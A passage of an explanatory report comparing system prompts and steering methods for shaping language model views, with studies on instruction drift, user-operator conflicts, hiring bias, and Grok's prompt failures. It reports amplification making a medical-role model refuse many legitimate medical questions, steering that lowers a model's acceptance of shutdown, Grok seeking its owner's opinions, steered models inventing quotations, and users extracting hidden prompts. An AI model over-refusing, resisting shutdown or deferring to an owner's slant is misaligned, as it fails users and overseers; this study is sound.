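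The paper is also inconsistent in places. In its experiment on steering strength, stock characters and style cues reached higher peak trait scores than personality traits did, which is hard to reconcile with final scores of 67.1 for characters and 90.8 for personality. The model used for the prompting baseline is Llama 2 70B in one caption but Llama 3.1 8B in the text. The broad difference between traits and public figures is large enough to take seriously, but the exact order of the categories is not reliable.

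A position on tax involves both attitude and knowledge. A steering vector might well increase a model's approval of the land value tax, but a good case for the tax also needs facts, such as the fixed supply of land. If the vector strengthens the attitude without eliciting the right facts, the model may make some up, as Tam's steered model did when it produced an untraceable quotation from a congressman.

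### Broad aims and exact wording

The target's specificity also matters. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, published in March 2026, tests this by dividing each aim into three levels. The first is a general aim, such as expressing enthusiasm. The second specifies a way to do it, such as with celebratory emphasis, and the third requires an exact marker, such as the word "hooray". For the land value tax, the levels might be to favour the tax, to favour it on grounds of fairness to tenants, and to use the phrase "unearned income".

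The benchmark covers personality, sentiment and features of language, with eight concepts at each level in each domain. Every concept has 70 training examples, five for tuning the strength and 30 for the test, so the tuning is properly separate. A judge scores concept, relevance and fluency from 0 to 4, and the overall score is again the harmonic mean. Averaging the paper's table over the three domains gives these results for Gemma 2 9B:

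| Method | General aim | Way of expressing it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt with one instruction | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Mean-difference vector | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| RePS, a trained vector | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

The vectors' averages are somewhat lower in the paper's text than its table implies, but the pattern is the same. On general aims, a one-sentence prompt and a vector worked about equally well. On exact wording, the mean-difference vector did no better than no intervention, while the prompt worked as well as it had on general aims. Training the vector recovered much of the loss on this model but less on Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, where the trained vector averaged about 1.0 on exact wording.

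One likely reason is that a required word appears only once or twice in an answer. If the steering vector comes from activations averaged over all the tokens, one "hooray" among a hundred other words barely changes it. Adding that vector at every token then has the same slight effect everywhere, whether or not the word fits there. A prompt contains the word itself, and the model can use attention to retrieve it where it fits.

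The near-tie on general aims also depends on how good the prompt is. When the prompt included three pairs of examples from the training data, its average score on general aims rose to 3.33 on Llama, compared with 2.87 for the trained vector. On Qwen the scores were 3.08 and 2.79, and on Gemma the two methods were still level. The added examples hardly gave the prompt an unfair advantage, since the vector had up to 70 to learn from.

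These results help explain why a mean-difference vector did well here after doing so badly on AxBench. AxBench took its concepts from descriptions of individual features, which Wu and colleagues say lean towards particular words and miss broader ideas. Many of its targets were therefore closer to a specific word, such as "hooray", than to a broad trait, such as enthusiasm. Vectors are best at the kind of change an operator needs to give a model a general political slant, and worst at the kind needed to make it stick to approved phrases.

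### Unreliable vectors

Some steering vectors fail completely and others work backwards, which average scores hide. Bas and Novak summarise a 2024 study by Tan and colleagues, which tested mean-difference vectors on many concepts and found that results varied widely from concept to concept. Many concepts didn't respond at any layer or strength. A few were "anti-steerable", meaning that adding the vector made the model show less of the trait. Tan and colleagues also found that superficial biases accounted for much of the apparent success on individual questions. For example, a vector might make a model favour option A over option B, and so seem to work when A happens to be the answer that shows the trait.

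The effect can also vary between questions about the same concept. Suppose a vector moves a model's score by 25 points in favour of the land value tax on 80 tax questions, and by 25 points against it on 20 others. The average shift is 15 points in favour, but a user who asks one of those 20 questions gets the opposite of what the operator intended. Experimenters should therefore report the share of questions on which the score moved the wrong way, for both the prompt and the vector.

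The distance between the examples with the trait and those without it doesn't reliably predict these failures. Bas and Novak compared this distance, which might suggest a clear direction when it is large, with the steering results for their 50 behaviours. They found a correlation of −0.045, which is practically zero. Fifty behaviours are enough to rule out a strong relationship, but not a weak one. An experimenter therefore has to steer the model to find out whether a vector works.

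More examples seem to improve steering. For a vegan character, Bas and Novak found that about ten were enough to find a usable direction, while vectors from 100 or more could take a higher strength before the answers became incoherent. The average gap between the two sets of examples shrank as they added examples, even though the steering improved. It may therefore be a mistake to pick a few extreme examples to maximise the contrast.

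Prompts aren't perfectly dependable either. According to Bas and Novak, Miehling and colleagues found that prompts often steer models more easily in one direction than in the other. A debating site might find that one sentence makes a model argue well for the land value tax, while the opposite sentence works poorly. An operator can at least read and rewrite a failing sentence, but can't tell what went wrong by looking at a failing vector.

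### Larger models

Nearly all of these comparisons used models with 2 to 9 billion weights, but Braun and colleagues tested thirteen models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, ranging from 0.6 to 70 billion weights. They had the models summarise chat messages, news stories and scientific papers, and used prompts or mean-difference vectors to push the summaries towards a topic, a sentiment or a reading level.

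Steering gave stronger control than prompting on small models, but the two were about equal on large ones. Both methods worked better on larger models, and prompting improved more. AxBench only partly matches this pattern, because prompting gained more points between the 2B and 9B models (0.344, against 0.144 for mean-difference vectors), though the vectors had the larger proportional gain since they scored so low on the 2B model.

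The vector's advantage on small models also has to be weighed against its effect on quality. On news stories, Llama 1B's summaries had an average sentiment of −0.08 with a neutral prompt, on a scale where positive numbers mean a more cheerful text. A prompt that asked for optimism raised this to 0.27. The vector raised it to 0.20 at a strength of 1 and to 0.79 at a strength of 2. But Llama 8B's quality was stable only up to a strength of about 1.5, and quality declined at lower strengths in smaller models, so Llama 1B's summaries had probably begun to get worse at a strength of 2, where the vector clearly beat prompting. Prompting had almost no effect on quality.

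The damage often matched the steering target. With positive steering, models sometimes added happy events that weren't in the article, and with negative steering they made up unpleasant details. Steering for reading level led to fewer invented details. This suggests that a vector favouring a tax is more likely to make a model invent benefits than one that only simplifies the language.

Braun and colleagues tried to limit the loss of quality by switching the steering vector off at tokens where the activations already matched the trait strongly enough. In tests on Gemma 4B, this preserved more quality but weakened control over the trait. The method resembles token-specific steering, but it uses a fixed threshold instead of a learned strength.

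Combining prompting with steering worked best here too. On Gemma 12B, a prompt and a vector at strength 0.5 together moved average sentiment to about 0.5 in the intended direction, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. Using the weaker vector avoids most of the loss of quality. At high strengths, however, the combination damaged the summaries more than steering alone did.

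The largest model in this study is from 2024, and current commercial models are far more capable. If prompting continues to gain more from scale than steering does, its advantage should grow further, but the evidence for this trend comes from mean-difference vectors applied at one strength to all tokens. No one has run a comparable test on large models of Heyman and Vandeputte's method, the strongest form of steering so far. Outside researchers could do so on an open model with 70 billion weights or more. For most commercial models, only the developer could, because customers have no access to the activations.

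## Where system prompts are too weak

In the tests on text models, a good prompt matched or beat most steering vectors. Those tests mostly asked the model to show more of something, in a short exchange where no other text contradicted the prompt. Operators may also want a model to show less of a trait, and their prompts have to work alongside company documents, long conversations and users who ask for the opposite. Prompts have failed in all these situations, although the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

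### Suppressing a trait

Phute and Balakrishnan compared prompts, steering vectors and optimised images on LLaVA-1.5 7B and Idefics2 8B, two small open models that accept images. They measured each trait with the forced-choice score, which is higher when the model favours the answer that shows the trait. The table gives the scores from their attempts to lower each trait.

| Trait | Model | Unsteered | Prompt | Vector | Image |
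|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | LLaVA-1.5 | 64.3 | 69.8 | 33.4 | 41.7 |
| Refusing requests | Idefics2 | 52.0 | 56.5 | 30.0 | 23.1 |
| Accepting shutdown | LLaVA-1.5 | 52.3 | 49.8 | 41.0 | 37.2 |
| Accepting shutdown | Idefics2 | 45.6 | 41.6 | 31.3 | 34.4 |
| Sycophancy | LLaVA-1.5 | 69.1 | 67.4 | 39.4 | 39.3 |
| Sycophancy | Idefics2 | 75.5 | 75.9 | 36.7 | 39.4 |

Vectors and images lowered every score, by 11 to 39 points. Prompts never lowered a score by more than 4 points, and the prompts meant to reduce refusal increased it on both models. Prompts were much better at raising scores, bringing refusal to 82.4 on LLaVA and 83.2 on Idefics2, where the vector reached 81.7. These results might suggest that a prompt can add a trait but not remove one.

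The wording of the prompts, which Phute and Balakrishnan took from a 2023 paper on steering vectors, may also explain the results. To increase refusal, they told the model always to refuse. To reduce it, they used a less direct prompt, which told the model to assume that people have valid reasons for asking and to be helpful, but didn't mention refusing. Similarly, to reduce sycophancy, they asked for independent thought and truthfulness, but didn't tell the model to disagree with a user who is wrong. They also tried only one version of each prompt, but searched for the best layers, token positions and strengths for the vectors.

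A difference of nearly 30 points on LLaVA's sycophancy score is probably too large to be chance, even though the test has only 50 questions. So these prompts did fail on these models. But the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the experiment can't show that a better prompt would have failed too. It would be much fairer to use the sycophancy data set's 1,000 training questions to choose among a dozen blunt instructions, such as "Give the correct answer even if the user believes something else", and then test the best one on the 50 test questions and on a current model.

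The images also have limits. Anyone who looks at the conversation can see that it contains a picture, so when *VISOR* calls the images imperceptible compared with written instructions, this is true only in the sense that nobody can read an instruction in them. The follow-up, *VISOR++*, put no limit on how far each pixel could change, because its tests didn't need any particular picture, so the image doesn't have to resemble an ordinary photograph.

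The images also don't work well on other models. *VISOR++* tested its trait-lowering images on seven models that weren't used to compute them. The largest drop was 7.6 points, and scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by 1.6 points at most. An operator who uses a commercial model through an API therefore can't yet rely on such an image where a prompt has failed. On the two models used to compute the images, however, the images barely changed accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, so the lower trait scores there aren't a side effect of general damage.

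### Realistic detail

A prompt can pass a simple test and fail a realistic one. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used language models to choose which job applicants to interview. They changed only the names on the résumés, to vary each candidate's apparent race or gender. If a model accepts 40 of 100 résumés under White names and 51 of the same résumés under Black names, the bias is 11 percentage points.

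Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In a simple version of the task, modelled on earlier studies, the instructions worked, and the four open models had a bias of about 2 points or less. Karvonen and Marks then added the name, location and culture of a real employer, taken from its public careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the bias of Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed biases of 6 to 9 points.

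Other small changes removed the bias and brought it back. When the commercial models wrote out their reasoning before deciding, they showed no measurable bias with Meta's details. The bias returned when the prompt told them to accept only candidates in the top 10%. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected nearly everyone under that rule, so Karvonen and Marks used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. Reading the reasoning wouldn't have alerted an employer, because neither keyword searches nor a review by GPT-4o found any explanation that mentioned race or gender.

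Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The models may have been overreacting to an anti-bias instruction in a prompt that also praised diversity. When Karvonen and Marks deleted the diversity language from Meta's description, the bias stayed about the same size, but the anti-bias instruction may still have contributed. Running the realistic task with and without that instruction would show whether it is too weak to remove a bias or helps to cause one.

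The main results also average over the four instructions, whereas an operator would choose the best one. Bias reached 15 points in some combinations of model, context and instruction, so the best instruction probably did better than the average suggests. But choosing it in advance is hard, because an instruction's effect changed with the employer and the rules of the task.

For the open models, Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the activations. For race, they rescaled the mean-difference vector between the two groups to get a direction u of length one. They then found b, the midpoint between the two groups' average positions along that direction. At every token and layer, the program replaces the activations h with

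h′ = h − (h · u − b)u

and does the same for gender. Suppose the average position is 3 for White candidates and −1 for Black candidates, so that b is 1. The program moves a token at 2.5 down by 1.5 and a token at −0.5 up by 1.5. Both end up at 1, and their positions on this direction no longer reveal the candidate's race. Constant steering would move both tokens by the same amount and leave the gap of 3 between them.

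This edit usually brought the bias below 1 point and always below 2.5. It also worked when the résumé had no racially distinctive name but mentioned a historically Black college. Karvonen and Marks derived the directions from a separate set of synthetic examples, not from the résumés. The edit lowered accuracy on MMLU by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma 3 12B. A simpler edit, which set the position to zero instead of the midpoint, badly damaged the Gemma 3 models.

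The anti-bias instructions stayed in the prompts, so the experiment measures what the edit adds to a prompt, not how well it would work alone. The edit also makes a model ignore something, so it wouldn't help the debating site argue for a land value tax. It might stop the model from tailoring its answers on tax to the user's apparent party, but political identity may not be as easy to isolate as race and gender were here.

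The hiring results are a good reason to test a system prompt inside the full text the product will use. An instruction such as "Argue in favour of a land value tax" may work by itself but fail after three pages about the site's history, values and house style.

### Long conversations

A system prompt that controls a model's first answer may have less influence by the eighth. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, called this instruction drift and found it in Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

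The researchers had two copies of the same chatbot, each with a different system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. To test whether a copy was still following its prompt at a given round, they went back to that round, replaced the other copy's message with a test question, and scored the answer with a short program. For a prompt that said to reply in French, for example, the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The test question wasn't added to the real conversation, so it couldn't affect later rounds.

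In 200 conversations between two copies of Llama 2, the model on average followed its own system prompt less as the conversation went on. It also gradually began to follow the other copy's prompt, for example by becoming more cheerful in reply to a cheerful partner. It had never seen that prompt, so it could only have picked up the instructions from the other copy's messages.

The likely mechanism is competition for attention. In one attention head of the smaller Llama 2 7B, the share of attention that went to the system prompt stayed nearly level while the model wrote an answer, then dropped sharply after the other speaker's next message. One head in one model isn't much evidence, and two things that decline together needn't be cause and effect. Li and colleagues therefore increased the prompt's share directly, replacing the share π with

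π′ = πᵏ

where k is between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 4% becomes 20%, and the share for the rest of the conversation falls from 96% to 80%. This made the model follow its prompt better. The result fits the attention explanation, although extra attention might help even if something else had caused the drift.

They compared this change with two other remedies, at settings that lowered MMLU accuracy by about the same amount. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked best late in the conversation, while the change to attention worked best early on. Classifier-free guidance, which calculates the next-token scores with and without the system prompt and exaggerates the difference, did very well in the first round but much worse later. The comparison used only five system prompts, so the ranking is tentative. Repetition is the easiest to adopt because it needs no access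 to the model's internals, but it takes up space in the context.

These results come from models that are years out of date, so they don't show how quickly a current model will drift, but the procedure is still useful. The debating site could hold a long conversation on other subjects and ask about the land value tax at the first, fourth and eighth rounds, each time in a separate copy of the conversation. The control would be the same conversation without the system prompt, because the conversation itself may change the model's view.

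A steering vector doesn't shrink as the conversation grows, but its effect on the answers might still fade. According to Bigelow and colleagues' theory, a long run of neutral answers would count as evidence against the trait, and the vector would have to outweigh that evidence.

### Conflicting instructions

Sometimes the user directly contradicts the operator. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Control Illusion* with pairs of requirements that no answer can satisfy together. For example, the system prompt requires at least ten sentences and the user asks for fewer than five. They combined six such pairs with 100 writing tasks and swapped the two requirements in half the tests, so that neither benefited from being easier to follow.

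The table gives the percentage of answers that met the requirement. For the last column, the prompt numbered the two requirements and the system message stated which number took priority.

| Model | Requirement alone | In the system prompt, against the user | With numbers and a priority rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 86.4 | 10.1 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3 | 6.8 | 37.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9 | 14.2 | 75.8 |
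| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2 | 20.3 | 76.8 |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4 | 42.7 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4o | 90.8 | 47.0 | 71.4 |

The models could follow the requirements, but they usually ignored the operator's when the user asked for the opposite. Numbering the instructions helped every model a great deal, although an operator can't normally number an instruction that a user hasn't written yet. Geng and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA on some kinds of conflict, but it improved on only some of the kinds it hadn't been trained on.

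A low percentage doesn't show whether the system role gives an instruction any authority, because the model may prefer long answers or follow whichever instruction it read last. Putting both conflicting instructions in the user's message provides a control. Geng and colleagues did this to measure the models' built-in preferences. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of control to calculate how much the system role adds, subtracting the rate at which a model followed an instruction in the user's message from the rate at which it followed the same instruction as a system prompt. If a model follows an instruction 40% of the time in the user's message and 85% of the time as a system prompt, the system role adds 45 percentage points.

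Across 41 conflicts over language, format, wording and style, instructions did 45 points better in the system prompt than in the user's message with Gemma 4 31B, and 20 points better with gpt-oss-20b. With Llama 3.1 8B, they did 29 points worse. The gain was only 2 points with Gemma 3 27B, probably because its chat template has no separate system role and puts the operator's text into the user's turn, which makes the two placements nearly the same.

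Overall, the eight models followed the system prompt in 10% to 96% of conflicts, depending on the model. All of them followed the same instructions at least 94% of the time when nothing conflicted with them. Wording that stressed the operator's authority raised gpt-oss-20b's rate by 27 percentage points but had almost no effect on Llama 3.1 8B, so wording that helps with one model may not help with another.

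In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found much better results across 32 model configurations. On average, the models followed the system prompt in 84.6% of conflicts with the user. Their overall scores, which also include instructions that arrive through tools, still ranged from 32.9% to 97.8%. Stricter system prompts helped only some models. The benchmark comes from HiddenLayer, a security company that also employs one of VISOR's authors and has a commercial interest in showing such weaknesses.

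The 84.6% isn't directly comparable with the rates in *Control Illusion*, because the conflicts and scoring differ. But Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested older and newer models on the same conflicts, and Llama 3.1 8B still did very badly, so much of the improvement probably comes from the models themselves. Operators should therefore check whether the *Control Illusion* result holds for the model they plan to use.

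Steering may help when the model doesn't give the system prompt enough weight. Balp-Straffon and colleagues trained classifiers on Llama 3.1 8B's activations just before it answered, to predict whether it would follow the operator or the user. The best was right 97% of the time, compared with 80% for a classifier that knew only the type of conflict and the order and style of the prompts. They then averaged the directions from four classifiers, one for each of four conflicts, and added the result to the model's activations at layer 12. The system prompt's success rate rose from 13.2% to 53.0%, counting only answers that weren't refusals, repetition or other broken text.

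The direction that best separated the two outcomes raised the rate to only 15.6%, which agrees with *AxBench*'s finding that good detectors can be poor steering vectors. Broken text also had to be excluded, because one vector seemed to double the success rate to 27.6% when 98.3% of its answers were repetition loops. The successful vector made no difference in two of the eight arrangements of the four conflicts. It was also tested on the same conflicts that had supplied the directions, so it may not work on the other 37.

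All three studies of conflict use a single user message, so they don't measure drift. Most of their requirements concern format or wording, though *IH-Benchmark* includes limits on topics and on the stance a model may take, which are closer to a stated view. The debating site should test the conflict it is likely to face, a user who replies "Give me both sides". It should also decide whether it wants the system prompt to take priority in that case, since a user who asks for balance may deserve to get it.

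### Amplifying the prompt

An operator who has access to the model's next-token scores can keep the prompt and strengthen its effect. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, run the model twice for each token, once with the operator's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". If z(target) and z(default) are the two lists of scores, the model chooses the next token from

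probabilities = softmax[z(target) + α(z(target) − z(default))]

Softmax converts scores into probabilities that add up to one. Here α sets the amount of amplification, not the strength of a vector. At α = 0, the prompt works as usual.

Suppose the debating site's model has written "A land value tax is" and only three words can come next. With the default prompt, the scores are 3.0 for "complex", 0.5 for "fair" and −6.0 for "glorious". With the site's prompt, they are 2.5, 2.0 and −2.0. The formula gives these probabilities:

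| Next word | Default prompt | Site's prompt, α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "complex" | 92.4% | 61.8% | 15.4% | 0.8% |
| "fair" | 7.6% | 37.5% | 69.1% | 26.7% |
| "glorious" | under 0.1% | 0.7% | 15.4% | 72.5% |

The model will probably call the tax fair at α = 1 and glorious at α = 2, even though "glorious" was unlikely under both prompts. The formula raises the probability of words that the site's prompt makes more likely, even if they remain poor choices, so too much amplification can make an advocate sound like a caricature.

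On the log-odds scale, the method multiplies the prompt's effect by 1 + α. The site's prompt alone adds 2 to the log-odds of "fair" against "complex", moving them from −2.5 to −0.5. With α = 1 the method adds 4, and with α = 2 it adds 6. This is useful when the model's training strongly favours the opposite behaviour and the prompt moves the odds in the right direction but not far enough.

The clearest gains came from prompts that conflict with being a helpful assistant. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen 2.5 14B to answer school maths problems as a weak student, it still got 91% right. Amplification reduced this to 31.5% at α = 1 and 11% at α = 2. On IFEval, where the instructions don't conflict with that role, α = 1 raised strict accuracy by 8.5 points on Llama 3.1 8B and by 1 to 2.5 points on the other four models. The average gain in the paper's table is 3.1 points, although its text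 gives 5.2. At α = 2, four of the five models did worse than with no amplification.

The test closest to stated views used short persona statements to shift a model's answers about its personality, politics, ethics and attitude to risk. With one statement, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.60 out of 1 for how far its answers could be shifted, and 0.73 with amplification at α = 2. With five statements and no amplification, it scored 0.85. In all five models tested, using five statements raised the score more than amplifying one, and combining the two gave the highest scores.

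Amplification also compensates for poor wording. Dong and colleagues wrote the IFEval requirements in five ways, and strict accuracy ranged from 56.8% to 63.8% without amplification and from 65.0% to 68.6% at α = 1. The best original wording gained 1.2 points, while the worst gained nearly 12. An operator who has already tested several wordings should therefore expect a smaller benefit.

The main risk is that the model overdoes the instruction. In one benchmark, the system prompt gave the model a specialist role, such as medical assistant, and told it to refuse questions outside its field. Llama 3.1 8B produced these results, in percent:

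| Setting | Answers questions in its field | Refuses other questions | Refuses other questions in disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No amplification | 98.9 | 17.9 | 1.4 |
| Against the default prompt, α = 1 | 72.5 | 60.6 | 15.4 |
| Against the default prompt, α = 2 | 43.9 | 80.7 | 30.4 |
| Against an opposite prompt, α = 3 | 96.2 | 62.8 | 4.8 |

The paper's text describes the model's willingness to answer legitimate questions as stable, but its table shows a fall in all five models at α = 1. A medical assistant that refuses more than a quarter of medical questions isn't much use. The last row replaces the default prompt with one that describes the unwanted behaviour, an assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. This limits the amplified difference to whether the assistant keeps to its role, so Llama kept answering medical questions while refusing far more non-medical ones. It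 still answered nearly all the non-medical questions disguised to look relevant.

The method needs roughly twice the computation because the model has to process the text under both prompts. It also needs the scores for the whole vocabulary at every step, which customers of commercial APIs generally can't get. Like a steering strength, α needs tuning on separate questions. Dong and colleagues suggest starting between 0.5 and 1.

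Amplification may not prevent drift either. Its formula is the same as classifier-free guidance with a strength of 1 + α, except that it compares the operator's prompt with a default prompt rather than no prompt. Li and colleagues found that classifier-free guidance worked well in the first round, but its effect faded in longer conversations. Dong and colleagues define their amplification method for a system prompt and a single user message, so the site would have to test it over many rounds.

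Amplifying a prompt can't fix one that shifts answers in the wrong direction, because it amplifies that shift too. On LLaVA, the prompt meant to reduce refusal raised the refusal score from 64.3 to 69.8, and amplifying it would probably have raised the score further. The operator should first measure the shift at α = 0 and rewrite the prompt if the shift is in the wrong direction.

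## Reading, auditing and removing a prompt

An operator who wonders why a model has started to favour a land value tax can read the system prompt. The provider (the company that runs the model) may also be able to read it, because the text passes through its servers. Users normally see only the model's answers.

Even the operator may not have the whole prompt. Convovo counted extra tokens in requests to Grok. If those tokens are hidden instructions, the operator of a debating site built on Grok would be unable to read some of the instructions given to the model.

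Some users persuade chatbots to recite their prompts. *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (in.gr, 2026), which draws on the Washington Post, describes prompts that an Icelandic hobbyist collected this way from the most popular chatbots. They ran from 2,300 to 27,000 words, and most of the rules concerned personality or company policy. The prompt for OpenAI's coding tool Codex prohibited mentioning goblins, gremlins or pigeons unless they were clearly relevant, apparently because users had noticed that ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

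A system prompt recited by a model is weaker evidence than the operator's own copy, because the model generates it like any other answer and can omit or invent lines. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy refused to show its prompt. The software developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, relayed this as a deliberate block, then added two other possible explanations. The display might have failed to show the prompt's markup tags, or the model might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated it.

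### Grok's old instructions

On July 8, 2025, Grok's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies. xAI described the prompt failure in unusual detail in a statement that Engadget quotes at length. At about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, it said, an update to some code that feeds the bot unexpectedly brought back a set of old instructions. They stayed live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot.

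Staff noticed the replies on the morning of July 8 and ran "multiple ablations and experiments" to find the cause. An ablation removes part of a system to see what changes. xAI did not publish the results or explain whether it removed lines singly or in groups. It blamed three lines:

- Grok should tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct.
- It should understand a post's tone, context and language, and reflect them in its reply.
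- It should reply like a human, keep the reply engaging and not repeat information from the post.

According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engagement above its values and to copy the leanings of earlier posts in a thread, including hate speech. xAI deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

The old instructions had other suspicious parts. Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) quotes a New York Times passage that mentions an order to be "maximally based", slang that the far right has adopted for defying mainstream opinion. xAI did not list this order among the responsible lines, and without the experimental results, outsiders can't tell whether xAI tested it and cleared it.

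xAI also described the cause as "independent of the underlying language model", in the words that KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes. Nobody had changed the weights, so this is true in a narrow sense. But a prompt acts only through the model that reads it, and another model might have stayed polite under the same instructions. Running the old prompt on a second model would show how much of the behaviour was specific to Grok.

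xAI promised in May 2025 to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, but Willison reports that the line about offending people does not appear in the history of those published prompts. He doesn't discuss the other two lines. xAI updated the collection by hand, and Willison recommended publishing each new prompt automatically when it goes live.

The promise to publish followed a failure in May, when an employee got round xAI's code review and Grok began inserting false claims about crimes against white South Africans into unrelated conversations (*xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*). xAI then said it would make sure nobody could change the prompts without review. In July, a congressional task force asked what checks the company had put in place (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok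 Antisemitism*, 2025). Review might still have missed the July update, because a reviewer who looked only at edits to the current prompt would not have seen old text coming back through the code.

### Finding the responsible lines

An operator who finds that a prompt has gone wrong can turn xAI's approach into a procedure.

1. Put the last good version back for users, and keep the faulty one for testing.
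2. Compare the two versions line by line, using the text that actually reached the model.
3. Remove one changed line from the faulty version, rerun a fixed set of questions, restore the line and go on to the next.
4. Delete the lines that caused the shift, rerun all the questions and compare the scores with those of the last good version.

The test questions have to resemble the cases that went wrong. An instruction to reflect a post's tone does no harm when the post is about gardening, so a test on harmless posts would not have revealed the problem.

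Removing single lines can also miss the cause. Suppose the debating site now wants balanced answers, but an update has moved the model's score for the land value tax from 60 to 85. The update added three lines. Line A asks for short paragraphs, line B asks the model to write as a tax campaigner, and line C asks it to treat the site's editorials as settled fact. These invented scores show what the operator might find:

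| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Last good version | 60 |
| Faulty version, with A, B and C | 85 |
| Without A | 84 |
| Without B | 81 |
| Without C | 80 |
| Without B and C | 61 |

No single removal lowers the score by more than 5 points, because B and C can each produce most of the slant alone. Removing both lowers it by 24 points. If two lines instead cause a problem only in combination, removing either one fixes it, so each appears to be the sole cause. The operator can check by adding the suspected lines to the last good version, first separately and then together.

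Testing every pair soon becomes slow, since 30 changed lines make 435 pairs. A quicker way is to remove half the changed lines and continue the search in whichever half matters, though this fails when each half is enough to produce the effect on its own. Deleting any line also rewords the prompt, which can itself change scores, so the operator should also test removing a few lines that can't plausibly matter.

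A company with several products may have to remove the same line from several prompts. Willison was surprised to find a line in Grok 4's prompt encouraging politically incorrect claims if they are well supported, because xAI had apparently removed it from Grok 3's prompt after the MechaHitler posts.

### When the prompt doesn't mention the behaviour

In the same week, users discovered that Grok 4 sometimes looked up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this on his first attempt by asking Grok for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Grok searched the web for Musk's stance and X for his posts on the subject, then answered "Israel". In another user's run, Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports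 similar searches for questions about abortion and immigration, but not for one about the best type of mango.

Willison had Grok recite its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither called for this behaviour or mentioned Musk. The closest instruction was to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question. His best guess was that the behaviour came from Grok's identity, since the prompt says that xAI built Grok and the model has information about who owns xAI. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, Grok wrote a long comparison of both sides despite the one-word limit.

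On July 15 xAI gave much the same explanation. It said that Grok, when asked what it thought, reasoned that an AI has no opinions and then searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to "align itself with the company". Nobody outside xAI has confirmed this, but it fits the results. Replacing the line that names xAI with one that names a fictional company could test it further.

An auditor who searched the prompt for Musk's name would have found nothing and might have cleared the product. Reading a prompt shows what the operator asked for, but the model's behaviour also depends on its training, its tools and the wording of the question.

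xAI dealt with the problem by adding text. The new line required answers to come from Grok's independent analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or past versions of Grok. By May 2026, according to in.gr, Grok's prompt also told it not to search at all when asked for a personal opinion on a political controversy that needs no search. These lines suppress a behaviour that no earlier line had requested, so deleting them could bring it back. An operator who strips a prompt down to nothing may therefore get a more slanted model.

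### Published prompts and disclosure rules

Few large developers publish their prompts. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, a May 2025 article in The Verge, lists xAI and Anthropic among the few major AI companies it had checked that do. xAI keeps a public collection on GitHub for its chat assistant and its bot on X. A year later, in.gr described system prompts as normally unpublished and invisible to users. Even a complete collection covers only the provider's own products. The debating site writes its own prompt, so its users would have to rely on the site to show it to them.

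Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, sets disclosure rules for the language models the US government buys. It forbids developers to intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's output unless the user asked for them or can readily find out about them. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing the system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other relevant documents (White House, 2025), so they can comply without disclosing the prompt itself.

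The guidance that put the order into practice is OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget. It divides disclosure into two levels:

| Level | What agencies request |
|---|---|
| Minimum, for every purchase of a language model | The acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; user guides; a way to report biased answers |
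| Enhanced, if the agency decides it needs more | System prompts, content filters, bias evaluations, changes by resellers and similar details |

System prompts are only on the optional list, as are any prompts that a reseller adds to the developer's. Reseller prompts matter because agencies often buy models through intermediaries. An agency that asks only for the minimum would not learn about either kind.

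Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memorandum, dated December 11, 2025, expires after two years unless OMB extends it. The Energy Department issued instructions to its contracting officers on May 8 in DOE's *Acquisition Letter No. AL-2026-05* (2026). The rules exempt national security systems, although OMB encourages agencies to apply them there too. The agency that signs the contract receives information, but the rules don't require companies to publish anything. A prompt disclosed at the time of purchase can also be out of date by the next morning, as Grok's was.

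### Auditing from the answers alone

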